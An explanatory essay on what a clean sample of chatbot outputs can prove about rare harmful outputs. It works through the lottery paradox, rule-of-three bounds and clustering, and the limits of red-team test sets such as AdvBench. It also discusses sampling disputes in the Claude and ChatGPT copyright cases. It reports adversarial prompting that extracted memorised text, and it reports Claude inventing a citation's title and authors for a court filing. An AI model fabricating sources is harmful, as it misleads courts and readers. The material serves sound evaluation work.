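# Can a sample show that a rare output never occurred? Statistical evidence and the lottery paradox

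## What does it mean to say that an output never occurred?

People who keep large records often check only part of them. An auditor or a surgeon looks through some cases, finds none of a certain kind, and says that the whole record contains none. Statisticians study how common something can still be when it doesn't appear in a sample. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief, ask whether odds alone can ever entitle someone to say outright that something did not happen. Their usual example is a lottery ticket. A record of chatbot outputs raises both questions.

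Suppose a company's chatbot has produced 100 million outputs and the company has kept them all. An analyst draws 1 million of them at random, reads every one, and finds none that gives instructions for making a poison. The analyst reports that the chatbot never gave such instructions, although nobody has read the other 99 million outputs.

The log is the full record of outputs that the claim covers, and N is the number of outputs in it, here 100 million. The sample is the set of n outputs that the analyst read, here 1 million. A hit is an output of the kind that supposedly never occurred, here a set of poison instructions. An output is clean if it is not a hit, and a sample or log is clean if it contains no hits. The rate, p, is the probability that a single output is a hit.

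The log has to be defined carefully. The statistician W. Edwards Deming used the word "frame" for the collection of identifiable units from which a study draws, and in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975) he pointed out that without a frame nobody can define even a complete census. Real logs may leave out data that a reader would expect them to include. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study done at OpenAI, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but most of its experiments excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, enterprise accounts and anything with a file attached. If those experiments had found no case of some behaviour, the finding would apply only to the kinds of conversation they included, not to all of ChatGPT.

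### Four claims in one sentence

"It never occurred" can mean at least four things:

1. No hit occurred in the sample.
2. No hit occurred in the log.
3. No hit will occur in future.
4. No hit is possible.

If no hit is possible, the other three claims follow, and if the log contains no hits, neither does the sample. None of these implications holds in reverse. The absence of hits in the log does not imply their absence in future outputs, or vice versa, because the chatbot may start or stop producing hits tomorrow.

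The claim about the sample could be wrong, even though it seems only to report what was observed. A single overlooked hit among the million outputs would refute it, and a second reader might find one. A program usually reads samples of this size. Williams and colleagues had a language model label each response for misbehaviour, and they say their labelling procedures "have been validated but may be imperfect".

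A single hit anywhere in the 100 million outputs, read or unread, refutes the claim about the log. If there is no hit, somebody with enough time could prove the claim by reading the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* counters the popular saying that nobody can prove a universal negative with the sentence "No adverbs appear in this sentence", which a reader can prove by inspecting each word. The same method works for a log, though it takes much longer.

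*Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality* (Nielsen, 2015) explains a distinction drawn by the philosopher of science Karl Popper, using his example of thrown stones. One can say that all thrown stones follow parabolas, or that all the throws measured so far did. The two sentences have the same logical form, but Popper counted the second as a statement about particular individuals, because one needs a name, a date or a pointing word such as "this" to pick out what it covers. "No hit occurred in this log" is a claim of that kind. "No hit is possible" resembles the law about all stones, and reading the whole log does not prove it.

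Reading an entire log cannot prove that an output will never occur, because it could still occur tomorrow. Deming (1941) observed that even someone who tested all of last month's production would have only a sample of what the same machines would produce if they ran again under the same conditions. Deming (1975) developed this into a distinction between enumerative studies, which ask how many units in a frame are of some kind, and analytic studies, which ask about the process that made the units, usually in order to improve what it makes next. A 100 percent sample distinguishes the two, because it answers an enumerative question completely, within the limits of the inspection method, but leaves an analytic question open. As a bad example, Deming cites a letter in which a large airline promised that nine aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before they entered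 service. Past tests cannot cover all future conditions. A chatbot will likewise get new users and new requests, and its maker may change the underlying model.

Deming also gave the example of a drug trial report which stated that researchers saw no side effects among the patients in three study groups over three weeks. Shortening that to "the drug has no side effects" makes a different claim from the same data. Surgeons seem prone to this mistake. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written when surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned against reading such a series as proof that the complication will never happen.

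A single hit at any time would show that hits are possible, but for a language model this can also be shown without one. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) treats such a model as a random process that builds an output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. The probability of the whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is zero only if one of them is zero. Someone with access to the model could therefore write out a set of poison instructions, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, and get a tiny positive number. That would refute the claim that a hit is impossible, even if no log contains one. Ordinary sampling would be a poor way to discover this because, as Dorman and colleagues note, when the probability is small enough,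 the estimate will almost certainly be zero.

A log can therefore lack the rare output by luck. If each output independently had a 1 in 100 million chance of being the rare one, a log of 100 million outputs would contain one on average but would still have about a 37 percent chance of containing none.

The analyst's report is in the past tense, and the natural reading is that it concerns the log. This is also the difficult case. No sample of past outputs could settle what will happen or what can happen, but the log is finite and complete, so reading the 99 million outputs that nobody has read would settle whether the output occurred.

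### Rare and never

A flat claim is an unhedged statement that no hit occurred. A rate claim is a statement about how common hits are, for example that fewer than 1 output in 100,000 is a hit. New evidence affects the two kinds of claim very differently, even though "never" may look like just the far end of "rarely".

Suppose the analyst reads a second million outputs and finds one hit. The observed frequency rises from zero to 1 in 2 million, and the claim that fewer than 1 output in 100,000 is a hit is about as well supported as before. But the claim that a hit never occurred is now false. The analyst cannot fix it by changing "never" to "almost never", because that would make it a claim about the rate.

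Rate claims and flat claims also differ in whether an analyst can choose how much error to tolerate. Deming gives the example of a buyer who estimates the value of a shipload of ore from samples. Before testing anything, the buyer decides what mistake would be tolerable, perhaps paying $500 too much, and plans the sampling to suit. An analyst can do the same with a rate claim by choosing a sample large enough to make an error above a given size unlikely. The analyst has no such choice with a flat claim, because a single occurrence in 100 million outputs makes it false.

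Statisticians who work on samples with no cases mostly estimate rates. They call this a zero-numerator problem, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defines as estimating the probability of an event that is conceivably possible but has not yet occurred in the available data. The answer is a number or a range. For instance, Eypasch and colleagues recommend a rule of thumb that divides three by the sample size. It would put the upper limit at about 3 hits per million outputs, or about 300 in the analyst's whole log.

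Williams and colleagues, whose data were about as large as the analyst's sample, wanted to predict how a new model would behave after its public release. They committed to their hypotheses in advance, including one that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a rate of roughly 0.003 percent. That hypothesis would still be true if a new behaviour just under the threshold occurred nearly 3,000 times in a log of 100 million outputs. It is much weaker than a claim that such behaviour never occurs, and a sample of feasible size can test it.

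### The lottery ticket

Someone holds one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets and a single winner. The draw has taken place, but the holder has not heard the result. The probability that the ticket lost is 999,999 in a million, yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, we are reluctant to say that the holder therefore knows it lost. We lose that reluctance once the holder hears a different number announced as the winner on the news, even though newsreaders occasionally misread numbers. Philosophers call "this ticket lost" a lottery proposition when only the odds support it. The odds are statistical evidence, meaning evidence that bears on a case only through how frequent or probable such cases are. The holder has learned nothing about this particular ticket, much as the analyst has learned nothing about any individual unread output. The two cases differ in that the rules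 of a lottery fix the odds and guarantee a winner, while the analyst has to infer the odds from the sample and there may be no hit.

### Probability, belief, knowledge and assertion

To ask whether the analyst is "justified" in saying "never" is to run together several questions that can have different answers.

Probability comes in degrees. On the analyst's evidence, the log might be 60 percent likely to be clean, or 99.9 percent. Believing that the log is clean, as the term is used here, means treating the matter as settled. A belief can be rational and false. A ticket holder who believed the ticket had lost, and then learned it had won, was wrong but perhaps not unreasonable.

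Nobody can know something that is false. Suppose two analysts at different companies each draw a clean sample of the same size from their company's log and reason from it in the same way. The first log is entirely clean, but the second contains one hit that nobody has read. Their beliefs that the logs are clean are presumably equally rational, but the second analyst does not know that the second log is clean. Whether the first analyst knows this about the first log depends on what knowledge requires besides truth, which philosophers have debated for decades.

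A hearer can have grounds to object to an assertion even when it is very probably true. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2018), in *Lottery judgments*, quote a case from the philosopher Timothy Williamson in which a speaker flatly tells a ticket holder that the ticket did not win, without revealing that the only evidence is the odds. Williamson thinks the holder may fairly resent this on finding out, however many tickets the lottery had. The complaint seems to be that an unhedged statement lets the hearer suppose the speaker has better grounds, such as having seen the result.

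Many philosophers hold that the odds never give knowledge that a ticket lost. Some of them, including Dana Nelkin and Martin Smith, also deny that the odds justify believing that it lost, though they allow the belief that it very probably lost. Engel (2020) rejects both positions in *Lotteries, knowledge, and inconsistent belief*, arguing that the ticket holder is justified in believing that the ticket will lose and also knows it.

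The distinction between "it lost" and "it very probably lost" also matters for the log. Ebert and colleagues cite Jonathan Sutton's suggestion that people use "I believe it" loosely, both when they believe something is so and when they believe it is probably so. An analyst who says "I believe this never happened" may mean only that it probably did not. That claim is much less objectionable, provided that the report includes the word "probably".

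### Why a good sample may not justify "never"

The analyst's sample is very good evidence that hits are rare. If the log contained 1,000 hits, or 1 in 100,000 outputs, a random 1% sample would contain ten of them on average, and the chance of it containing none would be about 1 in 23,000. The analyst can therefore dismiss the possibility of 1,000 hits with some confidence.

Now suppose that the log contains exactly one hit. The sample will miss it 99 times out of 100. If the log contains no hits, the sample will always be clean. A clean sample is therefore almost as likely with one hit in the log as with none. It is strong evidence against a thousand hits, but it barely helps to distinguish one hit from none, and the flat claim that the output never occurred depends entirely on that distinction.

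The analyst may have other reasons to think that the log is clean, such as a company filter that blocks most text about poisons. These reasons might make a clean log very probable, perhaps as probable as a given ticket losing a large lottery. But as some philosophers argue about lottery tickets, a high probability may not be enough for the analyst to believe or know that the output never occurred, or to say so flatly. Reading more of the log would raise the probability further. If those who deny knowledge in the lottery case are right, though, it is not obvious that reading anything less than the whole log would be enough for belief, knowledge or flat assertion.

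## If a sample contains no case, how common can the output still be?

The analyst found no hits in a million outputs, so the observed frequency is zero. Zero is a poor estimate of the rate, because a small enough sample will usually contain no hits even if the true rate is above zero. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of language models whose tools failed at random, gives an example. At its three lowest failure rates, from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10,000, the experiment ran 90 batches of 50 trials without a single failure. The experimenters had set these rates, so they knew none was zero. The expected number of failures across all 90 batches was only two or three, and the chance of getting none was about 9 percent.

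The usual margin of error doesn't work for a sample with no case. It depends on how much the observations vary, and here they don't vary at all, so the interval runs from zero to zero. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that estimates how many records in a database fit a description, and that was required to give a proper interval even when the sample holds no match. Statisticians get such an interval by asking how high the rate could be before a sample with no case would be surprising.

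### The rule of three

If each output independently has probability p of being a hit, it has probability 1 − p of being clean, and n outputs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the smaller this probability. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which it has dropped to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

In *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, Cook solves this by taking natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). The right-hand side is about −3, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

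This is the rule of three, which Eypasch and colleagues recommend. They call it Hanley's formula, after James Hanley, who wrote about such samples with Abby Lippman-Hand in a 1983 article in the medical journal JAMA, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" In Cook's example, a proofreader who has read 20 pages without finding a typo can estimate that fewer than 15 percent of pages have one. The three comes only from the choice of 5 percent. Choosing 1 percent would give 4.6/n, and choosing 10 percent would give 2.3/n.

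Solving the equation without the approximation gives the exact bound for a sample with no hits, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the general method, which covers any number of hits, in 1934. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound for a Fraction* (2023), an industrial standard for inspectors who find no defects, tabulates the exact values. The bound is 13.9 percent rather than 15 for 20 items, and 2.95 percent rather than 3 for 100 items. For the analyst's million outputs the difference is negligible, and the bound stays at 3 hits per million, or about 300 in the log.

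Two analysts may report different upper bounds from the same sample with no cases. A Clopper-Pearson interval is normally two-sided and allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end, which puts the upper end at about 3.7 per million. The rule of three allows the full 5 percent at the upper end.

An analyst can also work backwards from a tolerable rate to the number of clean outputs needed to support a claim that the true rate is lower. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a tolerance of 1 in 100 requires 299 clean trials in a row. If the true rate is 1 in 200, such a run will happen about 22 percent of the time. An analyst who saw one would be right to conclude that the rate is below 1 in 100, but wrong to take the run as proof that it is zero.

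### What the 95 percent refers to

If a 95 percent upper bound is 3 per million, the 95 percent describes how reliable the method is. If many analysts drew samples and calculated bounds in this way, at least 95 percent of them would get a bound at or above the true rate. This does not mean that there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is below 3 per million. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives the benefit of an "exact" interval as a success rate that never falls below the stated level. However, exact intervals tend to be wider than they need to be.

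The method's overall success rate may not apply to a particular clean sample. Suppose that 1,000 companies each have a chatbot with a true rate of 4 hits per million outputs, and that an analyst at each company reads a million outputs. About 18 of the analysts will find no hits and report an upper bound of 3 per million, which is too low. The other 982 or so will find at least one hit, and the Clopper-Pearson method will give each of them a bound above 4 per million. More than 98 percent of the bounds are correct, which meets the method's guarantee, but every bound from a clean sample is wrong.

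ASTM's standard describes confidence in two incompatible ways. Under its definitions, confidence applies "only to the long run proportion of cases", not to the particular interval. A few paragraphs later, it defines confidence as the probability that the unknown quantity is no higher than the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which is the set of probabilities assigned to the possible rates before anyone reads the sample. Cook shows that if the prior makes every rate equally probable, the chance that the rate is below 3/n is about 95 percent, but a different prior would change that figure.

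The figure of 300 hits is also an upper bound, not a best guess, and the log may contain none.

### Counting hits in a finite log

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate at which the chatbot produces hits, but the analyst's claim is about the number of hits in the log. ASTM's standard calls this number D and has a separate formula for it. The first output drawn is clean with probability 1 − D/N. The analyst doesn't put it back, so if it was clean, the second is clean with probability 1 − D/(N − 1), and so on for all n draws. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole sample is clean. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) gives the formula for any number of hits in the sample, called the hypergeometric distribution. For zero hits, it reduces to the number of possible samples that contain no hits divided by the total number of possible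 samples.

A random 1 percent sample misses any given hit with probability 0.99. If the log contains D hits, and D is small compared with the size of the log, the sample misses all of them with a probability very close to 0.99^D.

| Hits in the log | Chance that the sample misses them all | How many times more probable a clean sample is if the log has no hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.1 |
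| 69 | 50% | 2 |
| 299 | 5% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,000 |

The 95 percent bound is 299 hits, the smallest number that the sample would have less than a 5 percent chance of missing completely. The rule of three gives almost the same bound because the sample is a small part of the log. If the analyst had read half of the log, the finite formula would give a bound of 5 hits and the rule of three would give 6.

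To claim that the output never occurred, the analyst has to rule out even a single hit, which is the first row of the table. A 95 percent chance of finding that hit would require reading 95 million of the 100 million outputs. Even that assumes the sample is random and the reader never overlooks a hit.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Whether absence of evidence is evidence of absence depends on how probable the evidence would have been if the thing were present. Philosophers of science use a rule called the law of likelihood, under which an observation favours one hypothesis over another if the first makes the observation more probable than the second does. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the observation favours the first hypothesis.

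A random sample from a log with no hits is always clean, while one from a log with hits may not be. A clean random sample is therefore always some evidence that the log has no hits, so the saying is false for random samples. But the evidence can be extremely weak. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratios. A clean sample is only 1.01 times as likely to come from a log with no hits as from a log with a single hit.

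Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, applies the same idea to gaps in the fossil record. Few animals leave fossils, so not finding a fossil of an intermediate species is only weak evidence that the species never existed.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to a related view, that absence of evidence counts as evidence of absence when one would strongly have expected to find some evidence. Scientists who study the distant past seldom have such expectations, but they still argue from missing traces. Brewer defends the practice because treating a missing trace as evidence gives researchers a framework for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses that their main hypothesis relies on.

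This objection seems weaker for the log. A likelihood ratio requires only a difference between two probabilities, not a strong expectation. Because the analyst drew the sample at random, they also know exactly how likely it was to include a given hit, whereas a geologist has to estimate how likely a trace was to survive. Brewer's advice is still useful to the analyst, who might treat a clean sample as a reason to check that the search tool works.

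Each ratio in the table compares an empty log with a log that has one particular number of hits. The analyst wants to compare "none" with "at least one", but that comparison has no single ratio. The ratio depends on how likely one hit is compared with a thousand, if there are any, which is again a matter of priors.

### What a clean set of test prompts supports

Developers also look for rare outputs by red-teaming, which means sending a model prompts written to provoke harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how common harmful outputs could still be when such a test finds none. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. If none produces a harmful output, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174.

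Developers often want to show that a new model has half the harm rate of an old one, so Kaur also asked how well 520 clean prompts distinguish a rate of 0.001 from a rate of 0.0005. The likelihood ratio is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77, which means a clean result is about three-quarters as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of about 44 percent.

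The two figures are consistent. At a rate of 0.01, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful outputs, so getting none is strong evidence that the rate is lower. But 0.001 and 0.0005 are both far below the bound, and at either rate 520 prompts are more likely than not to produce no harmful outputs.

Suppose that exactly one of the 520 prompts produces a harmful output. That output is twice as probable at a rate of 0.001 as at 0.0005. The 519 clean outputs favour the lower rate, but the combined ratio still favours the higher rate by 1.54. Kaur measures evidence by the logarithm of the ratio, so that doubling the odds counts as much as halving them. On this scale, a sample with one failure is 1.7 times as strong evidence for the higher rate as a clean sample is for the lower rate.

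Whether a clean result or a single failure is stronger evidence depends on the rate. Kaur compares a rate with half that rate over 520 prompts and finds that the two results are equally strong when the higher rate is about 0.00133, or 1 in 750. For rarer harms the failure is stronger, and at 1 in 100,000 it is about 266 times as strong. For more common harms the clean result is stronger. At 1 percent it is 1.4 times as strong, but the single failure also favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would have produced about five failures.

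The crossing point is inversely proportional to the sample size. For the analyst's sample of a million outputs, it is about 0.7 hits per million, or 69 hits in the log.

These comparisons are between two rates that both allow hits, so they don't apply to the claim that the output never occurred, which a single hit refutes. Kaur similarly argues that one reproduced example is strong evidence that a model can produce an output, while a sample without one is almost no evidence either way.

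Kaur also tabulates how many prompts a developer needs to make various claims if none of the prompts produces the output. Each shift in odds is towards half the rate at the top of its column.

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below a calculated 95% bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds have shifted twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
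| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have shifted tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have shifted a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, enough for every claim in the first column but only the first two in the second. The analyst's million outputs are enough for the whole table. But no row covers the claim that the output never occurs, and adding columns on the right doesn't help. At a rate of 1 in 100 million, which would put one hit in the log on average, even a twofold shift would take about 139 million clean outputs, more than the log contains.

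Kaur assumes that a developer could run at most about 100,000 prompts, and concludes that for rates below roughly 1 in 70,000, a sample with no cases could not shift the odds even twofold. The limit on prompts depends on cost and may not last. The OpenAI study of simulated deployment used more than a million conversations.

Kaur acknowledges the other limits of the analysis. The mathematics is elementary and dates from 1983. The harm rates are assumed because developers have published few real ones. The test sets measure different things, and one tests whether models refuse harmless requests. Finding no case with test prompts gives no upper bound on the rate for real users' requests without a further assumption that connects the two.

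The sample sizes also apply only to roughly independent trials of a fixed kind. A skilled attacker who adapts to the model's answers may learn more from far fewer attempts. Kaur gives the invented example of a campaign that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign failed, the odds that the model is acceptable would be multiplied by nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would raise them at a rate of 0.001.

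### Prompts and outputs that come in clusters

The rule of three assumes that each of the 520 prompts is a separate chance to find a hit. But people who write test prompts often make many versions from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

Failures can also cluster. For *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took school mathematics problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. In a problem about a juggler's coloured balls, about 82 percent of the wrong answers from OpenAI's model gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A tester who never used 2/7 would miss most of the failures, however many versions they tried.

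Survey statisticians correct for clustering by dividing the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the average number of items in a cluster and r is the correlation within clusters. The correlation is 0 if the items in a cluster are unrelated and 1 if they are always alike.

Suppose the analyst had drawn 40,000 whole conversations of 25 outputs each instead of a million separate outputs. If the correlation between outputs in the same conversation were 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The sample would then be equivalent to about 294,000 independent outputs, and the rule-of-three upper bound would rise from 300 hits in the log to about 1,000. If the correlation were 1, each conversation would contain either 25 hits or none. The sample would then be equivalent to 40,000 independent outputs, and the log could contain up to 300 conversations with hits, or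 7,500 hits.

Kaur warns that this method is only a rough guide, because the design effect corrects for variance, not for the chance of finding no cases. A better method is to model the rate as varying from cluster to cluster. Under either method, clustering makes a sample with no cases more likely at any given rate, so such a sample is weaker evidence.

It also matters whether a report counts prompts or outputs. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore estimate what share of prompts lead to a harmful response but not what share of responses are harmful, even though responses are what users receive.

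The analyst's sample avoids this problem because the analyst drew single outputs at random from the whole log. If the log held 299 hits, the chance of missing all of them would be 5 percent, whether they came from 299 conversations or a dozen.

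## What goes wrong when real chatbot logs are sampled?

The analyst who read a million outputs had a complete log, sampled at random from all of it, and missed nothing while reading. People who sample real logs may have none of these advantages. Two American copyright disputes illustrate the problem. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers accuse Anthropic of letting its chatbot Claude reproduce their song lyrics. In a group of lawsuits against OpenAI, newspapers and authors accuse the company of training ChatGPT on their work, and the newspapers say that it sometimes repeats their articles. The logs were far too large to read in full, so the two sides fought over which part to examine.

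### How large a sample?

The Claude log held hundreds of millions of prompt-output pairs from the six months between September 2023 and March 2024. In March 2025 the magistrate judge, Van Keulen (2025), ordered Anthropic to hand over a "statistically significant sample" and barred the company from later denying that the sample represented the whole period. Chen (2025), a data scientist at Anthropic, pointed out in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* that statisticians normally call the result of a test significant, not a sample. Chen took the judge to mean a sample large enough to estimate how often users ask Claude for lyrics.

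An estimate of a rate p from n random records has a 95 percent margin of error of 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rare event this number means little until one compares it with the rate. A margin of one percentage point is fine for a rate of 50 percent and useless for a rate of 0.006 percent. The relative margin of error, E, is the margin divided by the rate. Writing Z for the 1.96 and solving for n gives

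n = Z²(1 − p)/(pE²)

Anthropic assumed that 0.006 percent of records (p = 0.00006) concerned song lyrics. With a relative margin of 25 percent (E = 0.25), the formula gives a sample of 1,024,365 records, and Anthropic offered 1 million. The publishers wanted a relative margin of 5 percent and calculated that this required 24.5 million records. The formula gives 25.6 million. Their expert may have allowed for the finite size of the log, since the usual correction for a log of about 570 million records would account for the difference.

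At a hearing in May, Anthropic's expert accepted margins of error from 10 to 50 percent, and the publishers' expert accepted 5 to 25 percent. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), van Keulen settled on 5 million records, which corresponds to a margin of about 11.3 percent. The odd percentage suggests that she chose the round number of records first.

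Anthropic's range matches the advice of two statisticians, Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke, whom one of the company's lawyers quotes in Dukanovic (2025), *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*. They suggest a relative margin of error between 10 and 50 percent for rare events, because a larger margin gives imprecise estimates and intervals that too often miss the true rate, while a smaller one requires a sample that is impractically large for many studies.

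| Relative margin | Records needed at 60 per million | Lyric records expected | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25.6 million | 1,537 | The publishers |
| 10% | 6.4 million | 384 | McGrath and Burke's lower limit |
| 11.3% | 5 million | 300 | The court |
| 25% | 1.02 million | 61 | Anthropic |
| 50% | 256,000 | 15 | McGrath and Burke's upper limit |

Chen's declaration to the court cited McGrath and Burke's article under an invented title and the names of two people who had not written it. Dukanovic had given Claude a link to the article and asked it to format the citation. Claude got the journal and year right but the title and authors wrong, and the law firm's check missed the errors. Van Keulen struck out the paragraph that relied on the citation and said the mistake undermined the credibility of the whole declaration. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the citation, though, and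 the real article supports a margin of 25 percent.

For a rare event, the relative margin is close to 1.96 divided by the square root of the expected number of hits. If an analyst finds no hits, the relative margin is undefined, because the ordinary margin and the estimated rate are both zero. The formula doesn't help such an analyst plan a sample either, because it needs an assumed rate, and the required sample grows without limit as that rate approaches zero. The rule of three still works when there are no hits. If Anthropic's million records had contained nothing about lyrics, the bound of 3 per million would have shown that the assumed 60 per million was at least twenty times too high.

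Nobody had drawn a pilot sample to measure that rate, although Chen said that a manual review of some records had confirmed that requests for lyrics were very rare. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers accepted the figure only for the sake of argument. They objected that one rate could not fit every question in the case, and that a million records would be too few to catch rarer events, such as Anthropic's founder using Claude to look for their lyrics. They were right about a million records, but their own proposal was not much better for catching such events. If the log held 570 million records, a random sample of 24.5 million would miss any particular record about 96 percent of the time.

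### Which records?

The publishers proposed taking records from a fixed set of days before and after they sued. Chen objected that people use Claude differently at weekends, that its user base was changing quickly, and that the days around the lawsuit might contain unusual traffic, including the publishers' own tests. Van Keulen ordered random selection, but required half of the 5 million records to come from the 27 days up to the lawsuit and half from the 156 days after it.

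This design makes it easy to compare Claude before and after the lawsuit, but if traffic was even from day to day, an earlier record was nearly six times as likely to be sampled as a later one. An estimate of the rate for the whole log therefore has to weight the two halves of the sample by each period's share of the log. The imbalance also matters when the sample contains no hits. Treating the combined 5 million records as one random sample would give an upper bound of 0.6 hits per million. But all the hits might be in the later period, which on the same assumption holds about 85 percent of the log and supplied only half of the sample. Allowing for that raises the bound to about 1 per million.

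The log also contained records from the publishers' investigators, who had prompted Claude for lyrics to see what it would produce. Any lyrics they obtained would refute a claim that Claude never produced them, but would be poor evidence of how often ordinary users get them. By May 2025 the publishers had disclosed 4,659 records from their investigation. Suppose, for illustration, that all of them came from the 27 days up to the lawsuit, and that the log held 570 million records spread evenly over the six months. The sample would then contain about 140 of them, compared with the 300 lyric records expected from all users at the assumed rate. In October 2025 van Keulen told the publishers to disclose how many of the sampled records were theirs, and how many of those had and had not produced lyrics.

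The two sides then disagreed over about 15,000 further records, which Anthropic had found by searching the whole six months for the titles and lyrics of the songs in the case. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), the publishers argue that these records are not a sample and that figures drawn from them could mislead. Van Keulen ordered the same disclosure anyway, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025).

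The publishers had a point about extrapolation. A keyword search picks out records that are likely to concern lyrics, so the share of them that contain lyrics can't be used to estimate the share in the whole log. However, a search of the whole log can be much better than a random sample for finding out whether something ever occurred, because it checks every record, though it finds only what the keywords match.

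### Twenty-four hits in 20 million conversations

OpenAI gave its opponents a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. In its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed that September, OpenAI says its expert searched them for the news organisations' work and found 24 instances of "verbatim regurgitation", a rate of 0.00012 percent. Regurgitation occurs when a model continues a memorised passage word for word. In a companion brief about books, OpenAI (2026) explains that a model may memorise a passage that occurs many times in its training data.

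At 1.2 hits per million conversations, a random sample of 100,000 would contain no hits about 89 percent of the time, and a random sample of a million would contain none about 30 percent of the time. An analyst would need about 2.5 million conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one hit. Finding none in a million would therefore not be unusual, and an analyst who concluded from it that ChatGPT never repeats these publications would be wrong.

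In a separate test, OpenAI's expert prompted the company's models about 710 randomly chosen works and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the regurgitation rate in that test is about 44 per million, or about 37 times the rate he found in real conversations. The bound should be even higher because the outputs are clustered, with many for each work. When he used adversarial prompts, written to force the text out, on 19 works, ChatGPT reproduced an average of 2.3 percent of their content. The absence of regurgitation in the 68,000 outputs therefore did not show that the models were unable to regurgitate the plaintiffs' work.

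All of these figures depend on what counts as a hit. Where OpenAI reports the 24 instances, it gives no minimum word count and refers to a separate statement of facts. A low minimum would count stock phrases any journalist might use, while a high one would exclude short borrowings. The longest verbatim passages OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words. The count for books also includes "near-verbatim" passages. Neither count covers summaries, which the plaintiffs also complain about, so a log with no verbatim hits could still contain many of the outputs at issue.

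OpenAI also reports the rates that the news organisations' own experts found:

| Whose analysis | Reported rate | Hits per 20 million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 24 |
| The New York Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 |

The last column shows that these analyses cannot all have used the same denominator. A search cannot find 0.4 of a hit, and even one hit in 20 million conversations would be a rate of 0.000005 percent. Some of the experts must have divided by a larger number, perhaps the number of outputs. The 20 million conversations contain 95 million outputs, so switching units changes a rate almost fivefold. The brief about books mixes the two units. It describes a search of 95 million outputs that found 14 hits, but its rate of 0.00007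 percent is 14 divided by 20 million. The plaintiffs' analyses may also have covered only their own publications, in which case the smaller rates estimate different things.

### How many in the whole log?

The Southern District of New York's *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025) records OpenAI's statement that it was preserving "tens of billions of conversations". If that means at least 20 billion, a rate of 1.2 per million implies at least about 24,000 verbatim hits, and 90 billion conversations would contain about 108,000. Chance alone makes these estimates uncertain, because a count of 24 in the sample is compatible with true rates from about 0.8 to 1.8 per million, or roughly 15,000 to 36,000 hits in 20 billion conversations.

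The estimate assumes that the sample represents all the preserved conversations, including those from other years and other versions of ChatGPT. It also assumes that each hit was in a different conversation and that the expert's search found every hit. It covers only the publications in the lawsuit and only what the expert counted as verbatim. A different definition of verbatim could change the total far more than random sampling error.

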